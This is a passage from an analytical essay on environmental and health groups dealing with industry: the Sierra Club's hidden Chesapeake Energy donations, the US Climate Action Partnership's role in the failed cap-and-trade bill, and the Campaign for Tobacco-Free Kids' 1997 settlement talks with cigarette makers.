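There is some reason to doubt that the spill hurt environmental groups that had partnered with oil companies other than BP. In *Penalties for industrial accidents*, McGuire, Holtmaat and Prakash (2022) used brand survey data from 2007 to 2017 to compare BP with a weighted mix of other companies whose earlier record resembled BP's. BP's reputation was still lower in 2017 than the comparison implied it would have been without the spill, but they found no evidence that other oil companies' reputations had suffered. Donors to environmental groups may be less inclined than the general public to distinguish one oil company from another, but it would still be surprising if the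 spill had hurt Chevron's charity partners and not Chevron itself.

A group that worries about scandals elsewhere in an industry can refuse to deal with the whole industry. United Way Worldwide, a large US charity network, avoids joint marketing with alcohol, firearms and tobacco companies, so it turned down a beer maker's offer that guaranteed a minimum payment. But such a ban protects a group only from industries it already distrusts. During the banking crisis, United Way also had to answer questions about its partners in finance, an industry that was not on its list.

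EDF's refusal to take money from its partners may offer some protection, because critics cannot say that a partner bought EDF's silence. Ruta told the Chronicle that the policy was partly about public perceptions and partly about keeping new ideas free for other companies to use. But the policy may not be enough to keep donors. If *Bad Company*, like Odziemkowska's dissertation, did not count donations alone as collaborations, then the groups that lost contributions had worked with oil companies, whether or not they had also taken the companies' money.

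## The Sierra Club and Chesapeake Energy's money

The Sierra Club, the oldest and largest environmental group in the United States, took far more money from a fossil fuel company than the Nature Conservancy did, and kept it secret. Between 2007 and 2010 it accepted more than $26 million from subsidiaries of Chesapeake Energy, one of the country's biggest gas producers, and from people connected with the company. Most of it came from Chesapeake's chief executive, Aubrey McClendon. The money helped pay for Beyond Coal, the Club's campaign against coal-fired power plants. The gifts averaged about $6.5 million a year, roughly 7% of the Club's annual budget, which was nearly $100 million in 2011 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sierra Club leader departs amid discontent over group's direction*. BP's gifts had been about 0.1% of the Conservancy's revenue.

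### Why a gas company paid for a campaign against coal

Beyond Coal began in the early 2000s, after a White House task force under Vice President Dick Cheney had called for 200 new coal plants. Power companies can burn gas instead of coal, so every coal plant the Club stopped gave Chesapeake a possible customer. "We're in a market share struggle with coal," McClendon told shareholders in June 2012, according to a news report that Kotcon (2012), a Club activist in West Virginia, circulated to other members. The Club had its own reason to prefer gas, which releases about half as much carbon dioxide as coal for the same energy. In Yandle's terms, McClendon was the bootlegger and the Club was the Baptists, and McClendon funded the Club directly.

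The Sierra Club and Chesapeake disagreed about what should replace coal. The Club wanted wind, solar power and energy efficiency, with gas filling the gap for a while, but Chesapeake wanted to sell more gas. The disagreement hardly mattered while the campaign was stopping coal plants, but it became serious when drillers arrived in places where Club members lived. Chesapeake relied heavily on hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, which forces water and chemicals into rock to release gas, and residents feared for their drinking water.

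### The chapters and the head office

Carl Pope, the Club's executive director, toured the country promoting the environmental benefits of gas, sometimes with McClendon, as Casselman (2009) reported in *Sierra Club's Pro-Gas Dilemma*. Meanwhile the Club's Atlantic Chapter, which covers New York State, was campaigning against drilling there. In October 2009 it called for a state ban on fracking for shale gas.

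The national office told the chapter that its resolution conflicted with Club policy. Chris Burger, who co-chaired the chapter's gas task force, recalled that at a meeting with national leaders, members "were told not to speak publicly" about the ban (Burger (2012), in *Fracking*). Beth Little, a board member of the West Virginia chapter, complained to Casselman that the national position made local activists look like extremists. Pope answered that many people who objected to drilling were using fuel produced elsewhere, often with greater harm to the environment. He accepted that the 20% of members who lived near drilling would be unhappy.

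Michael Brune replaced Pope as executive director in March 2010, and Pope became chairman. Brune came from the Rainforest Action Network, a more confrontational group, and met delegates from New York and Pennsylvania within two days of starting. After learning about the gifts, he advised the board in August to end them and to refuse another $30 million that he says the Club had been promised verbally. The board agreed and also barred donations from all fossil fuel companies and their executives. The refused money equaled about a quarter of the Club's annual budget, and the Club had to cut staff, according to Time's *How the Sierra Club Took Millions From the Natural Gas Industry*. Chesapeake says both sides agreed to end the funding, while Brune says the Club decided alone.

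### How the gifts became public

The Club did not tell its members about any of this for nearly a year and a half. In May 2011 Lisa Wright, an activist in upstate New York, asked Brune directly about money from the gas industry. He replied that "we do not receive any money from Aubrey McClendon, nor his company Chesapeake". This was true, because the gifts had stopped nine months earlier, but it gave Wright a false impression.

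According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sierra Club Tells Members We Don't Take Money from Chesapeake Energy* (2012), an insider tipped off one of the newsletter's reporters in late January 2012. The reporter asked the Club on a Monday whether it was taking money from Chesapeake, and two West Virginia activists asked Brune a similar question. They were told that the Club did not and would not take money from gas companies. The reporter then asked whether it had ever done so, and waited two days for an answer. On Thursday evening, a Club spokesperson offered an interview with Brune and pointed the reporter to a story that Time had just posted. The newsletter concluded that the Club had not wanted it to break the news.

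Brune gave Time a different reason for speaking out, saying that President Obama's praise of gas drilling in the recent State of the Union speech had worried him. Both motives may have been real, but the reporter's questions explain the timing better.

### Did the money change the Club's position on gas?

The Club's written policy became friendlier to gas while the money was coming in. Its 2006 energy policy tolerated existing gas fields as a transitional source but opposed new production, according to Robertson's *The New New Sierra Club Energy Policy* (2013). In early 2008 a trade magazine announced that the Club now endorsed the gas industry, and the Club's press secretary protested that nothing had changed. In his letter, printed in Darbonne's *Sierra Club Further Explains Its US Natural Gas Position*, he repeated the Club's opposition to new conventional fields on land.

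By October 2009 the national office was proposing to accept shale gas as a transitional fuel if companies used "best practices". In an email forwarded by Kotcon (2009), Ross Gould of the Atlantic Chapter called this a major shift and asked other chapters to object. The timing looks bad because the Club was asking chapters to comment on a gas policy without telling them that a gas executive was funding its largest climate campaign.

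Other evidence suggests that the Club would have supported gas anyway. The Environmental Defense Fund, whose policy was to refuse corporate donations, also backed gas as a "bridge fuel" to renewable energy, as did the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), another large national group. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., then a well-known environmental lawyer, called in 2009 for a quick switch from coal to gas. Fracking for shale gas was also spreading quickly, so the Club would have needed to revisit its 2006 policy even without McClendon.

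The Club's support for gas did not fall away quickly after the gifts stopped, which suggests that the money had not been sustaining it. In September 2010, a month after the board's decision, board president Robin Mann still called gas a "flawed but necessary transition fuel". That November, Brune wrote that gas "can be cleaner". Adams (2012), a campaigner for nuclear power, held the remark against him in *Not so strange bedfellows* and assumed the donations had influenced it, although they had ended three months earlier.

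The Club then changed its policy gradually. In August 2011 the board adopted a goal of using as little gas as possible and giving it up by 2050. Deputy director Bruce Hamilton explained that the Club had relied on outdated information about emissions when it supported gas, and NRDC was reconsidering its position too (E Magazine's *All Out of Love For Natural Gas*). Chapters still could not call for bans on fracking, as Burger later complained. The Club eventually opposed all fracking and announced that it would also oppose new gas-fired power plants (Sierra Club 2016).

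The change had also begun before the money stopped. On June 1, 2010, more than two months before the board cut off the gifts, Brune (2010) told staff and volunteers in *Natural Gas Initiative* that the Club would campaign for strict regulation of gas drilling, though he still described gas as part of the transition. Brune, the new director, disliked the gifts and was also more sympathetic to the chapters, so it is hard to separate the effect of ending the gifts from that of replacing Pope.

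Brune says that the Chesapeake money came with no strings and did not lead the Club to promote gas or play down its risks. Pope didn't respond to Time, but three months before the disclosure he had told the Los Angeles Times that falling individual donations had made the Club "more reliant on money that came with strings". He thought that giving up some flexibility to gain more clout was "a risk worth taking". Pope was franker about the trade-off than Brune, although he was talking about his fundraising in general and the article doesn't mention Chesapeake.

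Co-optation, if it happened, probably affected what the Club emphasised more than what it believed. The shale gas policy its board adopted in December 2009 was fairly demanding on paper. It committed the Club to opposing any drilling project that fell short of best practice, even where the law allowed lower standards. Less than two years later, Hamilton said he could not "point to a single place where it's being done right". If the Club had applied its own test strictly in 2009, it might have opposed most fracking. Instead, its leader had been travelling with a driller while its chapters were told to keep quiet about a ban. McClendon did not have to ask for this, because Chesapeake's money gave leaders who already liked gas a strong reason not to look too hard at its faults.

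### What the gifts achieved

By June 2010 the Club said that it and its allies had stopped more than 125 proposed coal plants over the previous five years. That count passed 160 by early 2012 and reached 184 by 2016. McClendon credited the campaign with stopping 150, though he was defending the donations to a hostile questioner at the time.

These totals overstate what Chesapeake's money bought. The campaign had stopped several dozen plants before the first gift arrived, by Brune's account in Sierra Club's *Clean Energy*, and hundreds of other organisations worked on it. Many of the plants also turned out to be unnecessary. Grunwald writes in *Can the war on coal still be won?* that after the 2008 financial crisis, utilities lowered their forecasts of electricity demand and struggled to justify building anything. The campaign would deserve credit for any projects that its lawsuits and hearings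 delayed until the crisis ended them, but nobody can say how many there were.

Beyond Coal did its better-known work after the gifts had ended. Its activists turned from blocking new plants to closing old ones, and New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, pledged $50 million over four years in July 2011. *Inside the war on coal* (Grunwald, 2015) reports that in May 2015 the campaign celebrated the 190th retirement from a fleet of 523 plants. By late 2025, utilities had closed or promised to close 390. McClendon's money deserves little credit for this, though it helped keep the campaign going until Bloomberg's pledge.

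Even with Bloomberg's money, the campaign benefited from the market. Running an old coal plant often cost more than building a new wind, solar or gas plant, and the Club's lawyers won cases by proving this to regulators. In Oklahoma, one lawyer got a utility executive to admit that his company's plan for an ageing coal plant assumed no new coal regulations for 30 years. Walmart and the state's hospitals supported her arguments about cost, and the regulators rejected the plan, but they later reversed their decision under political pressure. The Club won again in the state's supreme court, but the utility upgraded the plant anyway. The campaign probably sped up the closure of many plants that were already losing money, but it could still lose when politicians wanted to keep a plant open.

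McClendon expected gas to take over coal's share of the market, but it took only part. In 2015 about 13,000 megawatts of coal capacity closed, and new gas plants replaced about 4,300 megawatts of it, according to the Sierra Club's *The Coal Industry is Bankrupt*. Developers added about 8,600 megawatts of wind and nearly 7,300 of solar that year. Capacity figures overstate the contribution of wind and solar, which produce less electricity per megawatt than a gas plant that runs most of the day. Still, the Club got more of the wind and solar it wanted in place of coal than McClendon, its donor, might have hoped.

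The Club did not need Chesapeake's money to work with the gas industry against coal. While reporting in Oklahoma in 2015, Grunwald sat in on a private strategy meeting between the Club's lawyer and a gas-industry group that shared most of her aims in the case. The Club did not oppose the utility's plan to convert a coal boiler to gas. Beyond Coal now fights new gas plants too, which would have been hard to do while a gas company was funding it.

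### What the gifts cost

Some activists never forgave the Club. Sandra Steingraber, an environmental writer who lives above New York's shale gas, had long used a quotation from the Club's magazine calling her "the new Rachel Carson". In a letter published by Common Dreams (2012), she gave up the title and told the Club, "I'm through with you." Burger was less severe, writing that many members had suspected something of the kind and were relieved that the Club had admitted it, but that the national office had a long way to go to restore trust. In a Sierra Club (2012) newsletter article that also asked readers for donations, another Atlantic Chapter leader wrote that owning up to a mistake could strengthen bonds.

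There is no sign of a lasting loss of members. Paid membership had already fallen from 714,000 in 2005 to 616,000 by November 2011, before anyone outside the Club's leadership could have resigned over the gifts. Around the time of Brune's appointment, the Club had 1.4 million "members and supporters" (Courthouse News), and Grunwald put its membership at 2.4 million in 2015. These larger totals almost certainly include people who signed a petition or joined a mailing list without paying dues. They show that the Club could still recruit, but paying membership could have fallen while the totals rose. The clearest financial cost was the $30 million the Club refused, and it lost staff as a result. The board made that decision eleven months before Bloomberg's pledge.

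The disclosure also gave the Club's opponents an argument. A spokesman for the National Mining Association told Coal Age that the Club "took dictation and money" from a fracking company. At Chesapeake's 2012 shareholder meeting, the head of a conservative think tank questioned McClendon about the gifts. The same man then suggested that a rival industry might be secretly funding the Club's new campaign against gas. He offered no evidence, but the Club's history with Chesapeake made the suggestion harder to dismiss.

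### The source and the secrecy

In her letter, Steingraber criticises the Club for taking money from an industry her neighbours were fighting. She also makes a separate complaint, that it hid the money and then misled people who asked. The Club could have avoided the second complaint by announcing the gifts in 2007, when few environmentalists were paying attention to fracking.

Openness about Chesapeake's money would not have removed the first complaint. In January 2008 the Club publicly agreed to let Clorox, a bleach maker, use its name on a line of "green" cleaning products. The deal earned only $1.3 million over four years, and members were still arguing about it in late 2011. Pope defended it in *Conservation Groups & Corporate Cash*, a forum by Dorsey, Koenig and colleagues that followed an article accusing green groups of selling out to polluters. He wrote his reply while Chesapeake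 was still a donor but did not mention the gas money.

The Club would have had a conflict of interest even if it had publicly named its gas donor. In a September 2010 memo about the board's decision, Mann wrote that if the Club was to succeed in pushing for stronger regulation of drilling, "there can be no question of our independence". The conflict came from the source of the money, and the Club resolved it by ending the gifts.

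Keeping the gifts secret did separate damage. Chapters could not take them into account when they commented on the 2009 shale gas policy, and people who heard Pope praise gas did not know they had a reason to discount his views. If members had known, they might have forced the Club to stop taking the money sooner. The Club had respectable reasons to prefer gas to coal, and other groups shared them, but those reasons were harder to believe once the Club admitted it had hidden $26 million.

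The damage from secrecy also depended on who the donor was. The Club routinely kept gifts anonymous, and few members would have been upset to learn of a hidden donation from someone with no commercial stake in its work. Bloomberg gave almost twice as much as Chesapeake, but he gave openly and did not sell gas, so comparing the two gifts does not establish whether the secrecy or the donor's business mattered more.

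Some of the anger was reputational contagion, in which members who despised Chesapeake thought less of the Club for its association with the company. But the Club itself had misled Wright and the West Virginia activists, who would have had reason to distrust it whatever they thought of gas. In his August 2010 memo to the board, Brune warned that the "size and secrecy" of the gifts had prevented an open relationship with supporters. The board's decision that month dealt with future gifts, but the Club kept concealing the old ones until a reporter was about to reveal them.

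## The US Climate Action Partnership

BP and the Nature Conservancy had lobbied Congress together as members of the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large companies and environmental groups that launched in January 2007. Unlike the Sierra Club, which had hidden its tie to Chesapeake, USCAP's members announced their ties from the start. The environmental groups also paid dues instead of receiving a company's money. They mainly risked losing the freedom to demand more than their partners would accept.

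The coalition wanted a federal cap-and-trade law. Under cap and trade, a government limits total emissions, lowers the limit over time and issues permits equal to that limit. Each company must hold enough permits to cover its emissions, and companies that cut emissions cheaply can sell their spare permits to companies that cannot.

### How the members bargained

*The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013) traces USCAP to talks that began in 2004 between Fred Krupp of EDF, Jonathan Lash of the World Resources Institute and Jeffrey Immelt, chief executive of General Electric. By the end of 2008 the coalition had 32 members. The companies included General Electric, DuPont, Alcoa, BP, Shell, ConocoPhillips and Duke Energy, which ran 20 coal-burning power plants. The environmental members included EDF, NRDC, the World Resources Institute, the Nature Conservancy and the Pew Center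 on Global Climate Change. Members paid dues of up to $100,000 a year, chief executives had to take part, and every decision needed consensus.

The companies joined because they expected regulation and wanted to shape it. Michael Parr, who managed government affairs at DuPont, said, "You're either at the table or on the menu." In April 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. Companies preferred a single national market to EPA rules that might change with each president, and they hoped a federal law would preempt state programmes.

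Much of the bargaining concerned free permits and offsets. Electric utilities wanted the largest share of free permits because they had emitted the most in the past, and oil refiners wanted a sizable share too. This was mostly an argument about money, because free permits do not raise the cap and a company without them would have to buy permits at a government auction. Offsets, however, can affect the climate directly, because they let a company emit more by paying for cuts outside the cap, such as slower deforestation. If those cuts would have happened anyway, total emissions end up higher than the cap implies.

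USCAP's members published their agreement, *A Blueprint for Legislative Action*, on January 15, 2009, five days before Barack Obama became president. It proposed cutting emissions to between 80% and 86% of the 2005 level by 2020 and to 20% by 2050. The environmental groups had wanted a cut of 25% to 40% below the 1990 level by 2020. Because emissions had grown by nearly 20% between 1990 and 2005, the agreed 2020 range was roughly the 1990 level. The companies, for their part, accepted a mandatory limit across the whole economy.

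The blueprint also tied these targets to a large supply of offsets. The Carbon Tax Center's *USCAP blueprint chorus sings complex tune to half empty caucus room* (2009) gives the figure as 1.5 billion tons. The members warned that if Congress allowed fewer offsets, it would need weaker targets to keep costs the same.

A footnote allowed members to campaign for the 2020 target they preferred, but only within the agreed range. Until then, they had often disagreed in public. In 2007, for example, Duke's chief executive, Jim Rogers, praised a Senate bill with a ceiling on permit prices, and the coalition's environmental members opposed it. EDF had also kept its right to dissent when it worked with McDonald's. By signing the blueprint, EDF and the other groups gave up some of that freedom before Congress had begun to write the bill.

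### From the House to the Senate

Democratic Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey used the blueprint as a foundation for their bill, according to Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010). Waxman, who chaired the responsible committee, urged Krupp to push for deeper cuts than USCAP was proposing. Krupp replied that the companies would be flexible about cuts if they could have free permits. The journalist Eric Pooley wrote in a book on the campaign that Waxman was "a little surprised to be hearing this industry argument from an enviro".

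The table follows the main proposals. The targets for 2020 changed little, and much of the fighting was over who would pay.

| Proposal | Cut by 2020, from 2005 | Notable terms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USCAP blueprint, January 2009 | 14–20% | Many free permits at first; 1.5 billion tons of offsets | Foundation for the House bill |
| Waxman–Markey draft, March 2009 | 20% | 2 billion tons of offsets; no decision on free permits | Greenpeace called it a "good first step" |
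| Waxman–Markey bill, June 2009 | 17% | 85% of permits free | Passed the House |
| Senator Barbara Boxer's bill, autumn 2009 | 20% | Kept the EPA's power over greenhouse gases | Left committee 11–1 during a Republican boycott |
| Cantwell–Collins bill, December 2009 | 20%, carbon dioxide only | Auctioned every permit and returned money to households | Faded in spring 2010 |
| Kerry–Lieberman draft, spring 2010 | 17% | Took more power from the EPA and the states than the House bill | Found no Republican supporter |

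Obama had campaigned on selling all the permits, but Waxman needed the votes of Democrats from coal states and agreed to give most of them away. On June 26, 2009, the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212, with 44 Democrats against it and eight Republicans in favour. Neither chamber had passed a comprehensive cap on carbon before. The coalition was already splitting. Caterpillar, the maker of construction and mining equipment, withdrew its support for the bill that day, and ConocoPhillips opposed it because it gave refiners too few permits.

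In the Senate the bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Over the summer, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted House members who had voted for it. Senators John Kerry, Joe Lieberman and Lindsey Graham, the only Republican of the three, then tried to draft a compromise that included more offshore drilling and nuclear power. In January 2010 the Democrats lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts, which left them one vote short of 60.

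BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left USCAP on February 16. ConocoPhillips (2010) complained that the bills penalised US refiners and ignored how natural gas could help reduce emissions. According to industry figures in Power Magazine's *Three Firms Quit USCAP*, the House bill would have given refiners 2% of the permits, enough to cover about half of refining emissions. A BP spokesman quoted in AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010) said that concessions to coal would leave demand for gas flat or falling for 10 to 15 years. These companies behaved much like Yandle's bootleggers, who cared more about a rule's details than its principle. ConocoPhillips still said it favoured a mandatory federal law.

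The Deepwater Horizon explosion on April 20 made it much harder to offer senators offshore drilling in return for their votes. Two days later Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said he would take up immigration before climate, and Graham soon quit the talks. On July 22, Senate Democrats dropped the climate bill without a floor vote.

### Skocpol's case against the coalition

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, thought the partnership itself had weakened the environmental groups. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) begins with what each side could do if the bargain went badly. A company could negotiate the best terms for itself inside USCAP while its trade association fought the resulting bill. The company would then have helped write the bill if it passed, and could carry on as before if it didn't.

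Many of the partnership's members also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, the National Association of Manufacturers or the US Chamber of Commerce, all of which opposed climate legislation. Meager (2024), in *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate*, reported that companies still often argue for climate policy in public while belonging to associations that obstruct it.

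EDF and NRDC could not hedge this way. They wanted a law more than the companies did, and the coalition would have fallen apart if they had campaigned against its terms. Krupp had also built his career on the idea that deals with business could save the environment. According to Skocpol, the groups therefore kept making concessions on free permits and offsets. Having to defend each concession stopped them from pressing for a stronger bill. When the companies failed to win over enough senators, the groups had no other way to apply pressure.

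Bartosiewicz and Miley describe two episodes that support her view. In March 2009, Reid told Krupp and Rogers that he might use budget reconciliation, which needs only 51 Senate votes. According to Pooley, they talked him out of it. The idea might have failed anyway, because the chairman of the Senate budget committee opposed it. But a group free to press for the strongest possible law would have had good reason to welcome it.

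The second episode concerned the bill from Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, which would have auctioned every permit and returned an average of $1,100 a year to a family of four. Most of the large environmental groups treated it as a distraction. Krupp had told one campaigner in 2008 that supporting this approach "would be a disaster". The Rockefeller Family Fund, which had supported the approach, commissioned Bartosiewicz and Miley's report but gave them full editorial freedom. The electric utilities never backed the bill, so it isn't clear that it could have passed.

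Skocpol overstates how much the partnership forced the groups to concede. The National Wildlife Federation, a USCAP member, decided that the blueprint was too weak and left shortly before its release. Other groups could have left too, though it would have been harder for those that had committed more to the coalition. Waxman also agreed to much of the free allocation to win over coal-state Democrats, who would have had the same leverage without USCAP.

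### The comparison with health reform

Skocpol contrasts USCAP with Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community organisations that campaigned for the health reform Obama signed in March 2010. HCAN raised $47 million over two years, including $27 million from the foundation Atlantic Philanthropies. Each organisation on its steering committee had to assign two staff members to the campaign and contribute at least $500,000 in resources, including $100,000 in cash. Smaller groups led by minorities could pay less.

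The money paid for a field operation that began well before the 2008 election. HCAN planned to work through existing local organisations in all 50 states, contracting a lead organisation in each to deliver events and lobbying. It pressured nearly all Democrats in Congress, including those who already said they supported reform.

HCAN also had its own demand for a "public option", a government insurance plan that people could choose instead of a private one. It treated private insurers as opponents while other reformers were negotiating with the industry. When the public option failed in the Senate, HCAN dropped it but kept its local groups pressing Democrats to pass the rest of the bill. Skocpol thinks this pressure helped save the bill after the Democrats lost the Massachusetts seat.

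The climate campaign had plenty of money but no equivalent of HCAN. Its main outside effort, Clean Energy Works, received as much as $50 million and sent about 200 organisers to more than two dozen states. But it started only after the House vote and spent about 60% of its money on media. "We didn't go in and lobby this bill," its director, Paul Tewes, told Bartosiewicz and Miley. HCAN could threaten to make trouble for a Democrat who weakened the health bill, whereas Clean Energy Works tried to create a favourable mood for whatever the negotiators produced.

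Health reform is an imperfect comparison because it could pass with Democratic votes alone. A cap on carbon divided Democrats, and even a very good field campaign might not have persuaded senators from coal states. It is also hard to say how much HCAN achieved. It did not get the public option, and the Washington insiders Skocpol interviewed about health reform, especially those in the Senate, dismissed its efforts. Skocpol says only that HCAN "probably" contributed to the victory.

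Skocpol expects reformers to keep compromising with willing businesses, but wants a broader movement to press politicians from outside at the same time.

### Pooley's reply

Pooley, who had covered USCAP's leaders as a reporter before joining EDF, answered Skocpol in Grist, an environmental magazine. He wrote that USCAP had broken business's "de facto veto" over climate legislation and was the biggest reason the bill passed the House. Its founders had never expected it to win the Senate alone. They also sought alliances with unions, veterans and religious groups, but none became as strong as the one with business. "The real problem was execution, not strategy," he argued. He also blamed the Tea Party, the oil industry's fight against the bill and Obama's decision to put health care first.

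It is hard to know how much USCAP contributed to the House vote. The bill would have failed without its eight Republican supporters, and winning over Republicans was one of the coalition's main purposes. But no one has shown that member companies persuaded those eight. The bill also had a determined committee chairman, a supportive Speaker and a president who lobbied wavering members until the night before the vote. An aide to Markey told Pooley that the bill would not have passed without the White House. USCAP's clearest contribution was a detailed plan that some large polluters had already accepted, which made it harder to claim that all businesses opposed the bill.

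Saying that the veto "broke" overstates what happened. The oil and gas industries spent $44.5 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2009, 48% more than a year earlier, and $175 million over the whole year. Some of the first-quarter money went towards fighting USCAP's plan, although Pooley says that the large oil companies sat out the House battles and joined the fight only that summer. USCAP spent nearly $2.7 million on climate lobbying from 2008 to 2010, though its members also lobbied separately.

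Pooley's explanation for the weak outside campaign partly supports Skocpol. He says many groups with strong local networks stayed out because the bill's content did not inspire them. The bargain with industry had partly shaped that content, so it made the outside campaign harder to build.

He also says there was no time to build a grassroots movement after the 2008 election. But the coalition 1Sky had begun organising for climate legislation in 2007. It signed up 643 partner groups and fielded some 2,300 volunteers in 29 states on about $5 million over three years. Its leaders told Bartosiewicz and Miley that large climate funders had turned down its requests for money. One funder told Betsy Taylor, a co-founder, "I don't believe grassroots make any difference." The lack of an outside campaign was at least partly a choice by funders and environmental groups. 1Sky eventually opposed the Kerry–Lieberman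 draft because it took away the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases.

Even so, Pooley is right that no outside campaign would have been certain to win 60 senators. Congressional staff told Bartosiewicz and Miley they doubted that any amount of public support would have been enough. Boxer's bill, which was stronger than the House's, won no Republican support on her committee.

### Lobbying and the bill's chances

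Later research suggests that friendly companies did not fully offset hostile ones. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, combined lobbying records with forecasts of how the bill would change the value of publicly listed companies. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. Those that expected to lose lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain. Meng and Rode's game-theoretic model estimated that lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, which Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* gives as a fall from 55% to 42%.

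This result counts against the hope that a few large companies could neutralise the rest of industry. It does not measure USCAP's own effect, because the coalition did more than lobby and the 13 points combine the effects of lobbying by supporters and opponents. The estimate also depends on the model, and no one can observe the probability that a single bill would have passed. Even if the estimate is exactly right, the bill would have had only a slightly better than even chance without lobbying, so the other causes that Skocpol and Pooley argue about could still have mattered a great deal.

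The same research offers some support for bargaining over permits. emLab, the Santa Barbara research group that presented the study, says better targeting of free permits could have made a cap-and-trade bill more likely to pass. A free permit achieves little politically if it goes to a company that would have supported the bill anyway, but it may quieten an effective opponent. Environmental groups could therefore have had good reasons to accept many free permits. But it mattered who got them, and in a coalition that worked by consensus, member companies had the best chance to ask for them.

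### What the companies wanted

The companies' motives are also in dispute. Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, concluded that industry worked mainly to preserve the status quo, while companies joined the cap-and-trade coalition to shape a law that might be inevitable. This fits Skocpol's account of companies hedging, and the timing of the departures. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left less than a month after the Democrats lost their 60th Senate vote, when a law no longer looked inevitable. They also objected to the bill's terms, so the timing is only suggestive.

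*A Snowball's Chance in Hell* (2018), a Cambridge University Press blog post by a scholar who had studied the coalition, defends the companies' sincerity. It points out that business support for climate action grew after the bill failed. In 2017, for instance, many large companies, including ExxonMobil and Chevron, urged President Trump to stay in the Paris climate agreement. The post also explains how an oil company could profit from a carbon price, which would help its natural gas displace coal.

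Signing a letter about Paris cost a company much less than a binding cap would have, so these later statements are weak evidence of what USCAP's members would have accepted in 2009. Members' motives probably also varied. General Electric, the country's largest maker of wind turbines, could expect to make billions of dollars from cleaner energy, while ConocoPhillips had investments in Canadian oil sands.

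A company's sincerity about wanting a cap on emissions mattered less for the environmental groups than it might seem, because even a sincere company wanted a cap that favoured its own business and could leave if it did not get one. Sincere or not, a company could bargain harder than a group that needed the law to pass.

### Bargaining power and reputation

Most of the evidence about USCAP concerns lost bargaining power, and much less of it suggests that the groups lost standing because of their partners' reputations. Krupp's argument surprised Waxman, but he still built his bill on the blueprint. Republicans attacked the coalition at a hearing on the day it released the blueprint, and Senator Bob Corker told its chief executives, "You all should be ashamed of yourselves." He was rebuking the companies for backing what Republicans saw as ruinously expensive legislation during an economic crisis.

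Rahm Emanuel, Obama's chief of staff at the time, did lose patience with the environmental groups. He told funders in 2011 that the groups had claimed the support of five Republican senators and had none. If his account is fair, the damage to their credibility came from misjudging their Republican support rather than from their alliance with industry.

Fellow campaigners were angrier, but mostly about the terms of the deal. ThinkProgress' *NRDC and EDF endorse the weak, coal-friendly, rip-offset-heavy USCAP climate plan* called the blueprint "unilateral disarmament" and said the environmental signatories had "a lot of explaining to do". The blogger later added a note saying that the climate bill had turned out better than he expected. Greenpeace had distrusted USCAP from the start, yet it praised the March draft of Waxman–Markey and turned against the bill only after the committee had weakened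 it. Greenpeace would have had no reason to welcome the draft if the companies' involvement had been enough to discredit the bill.

Donors and members may have reacted differently, but no one seems to have measured USCAP's effect on either. The groups' 2010 accounts would not settle the question, because the oil spill also affected donations that year.

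## Anti-smoking groups' negotiations with Philip Morris

The environmental groups in USCAP could bargain with companies that stood to profit from a cap on emissions. Anti-smoking groups had no such partners, because every cigarette maker earns its money from a product that kills many of its customers. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids told Frontline (*Matthew Myers*) that he had called tobacco executives "the greatest mass murderers in the history of mankind". But in 1997 he joined closed talks with them on a national settlement of the lawsuits against the industry, which later fell apart in Congress. His organisation then bargained with Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company, over a law to regulate cigarettes, which Congress passed in 2009.

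The Campaign's largest funders were the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which supports health work, and big health charities. The Campaign negotiated with the industry but received no grant from it.

### Why Myers joined the 1997 talks

By early 1997 the cigarette companies had good reasons to settle. Dozens of states were suing them to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had claimed authority over cigarettes the previous August. Liggett, a smaller company, had broken with the others and given internal documents to the states.

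On April 3 Myers met the chairmen of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds at a hotel in Virginia. He told Frontline that he had expected the talks to last one afternoon. Testifying in 2005 as a government witness against the industry, he said the White House and the state attorneys general had wanted him at the talks because he knew which measures health experts thought most important (Myers, in *United States' Written Direct Examination of Matthew L. Myers*).

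Myers thought that some kind of deal would reach Congress whether or not health groups took part, and that politicians would ignore a movement that only said no. He also doubted that the lawsuits would destroy the industry. Most attorneys general were ready to settle, and he did not expect judges to order wholesale changes in how companies sold cigarettes. He did not want to put the companies out of business either, because that would not help the 45 to 50 million Americans already addicted.

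The heads of several large health charities learned of the first meeting in a conference call that night. By Myers's account, they hoped he would continue the talks while they decided who else should attend. He told the companies that he spoke for nobody. He had no authority to make concessions, yet any deal he helped write would look like one that health groups had accepted.

News of the talks got out in less than two weeks. The Campaign then said publicly that it did not want any settlement to weaken the FDA's authority over tobacco (Novelli and Myers (1997), in *Statement*).

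### The terms

The deal that the negotiators announced on June 20 would have weakened the FDA's authority over cigarettes. The agency could not have banned nicotine for the first 12 years. Before limiting nicotine or requiring other changes to cigarettes, it would have had to hold trial-like proceedings and meet unusually demanding standards of proof.

The companies agreed to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, give up billboards and stop using cartoons and human figures in advertisements. They would pay fines if youth smoking did not fall by 60% within ten years. In return, the deal would have settled the state lawsuits and the pending class actions, in which many smokers sue together. It would also have blocked future class actions, ruled out some punitive damages and capped the companies' liability.

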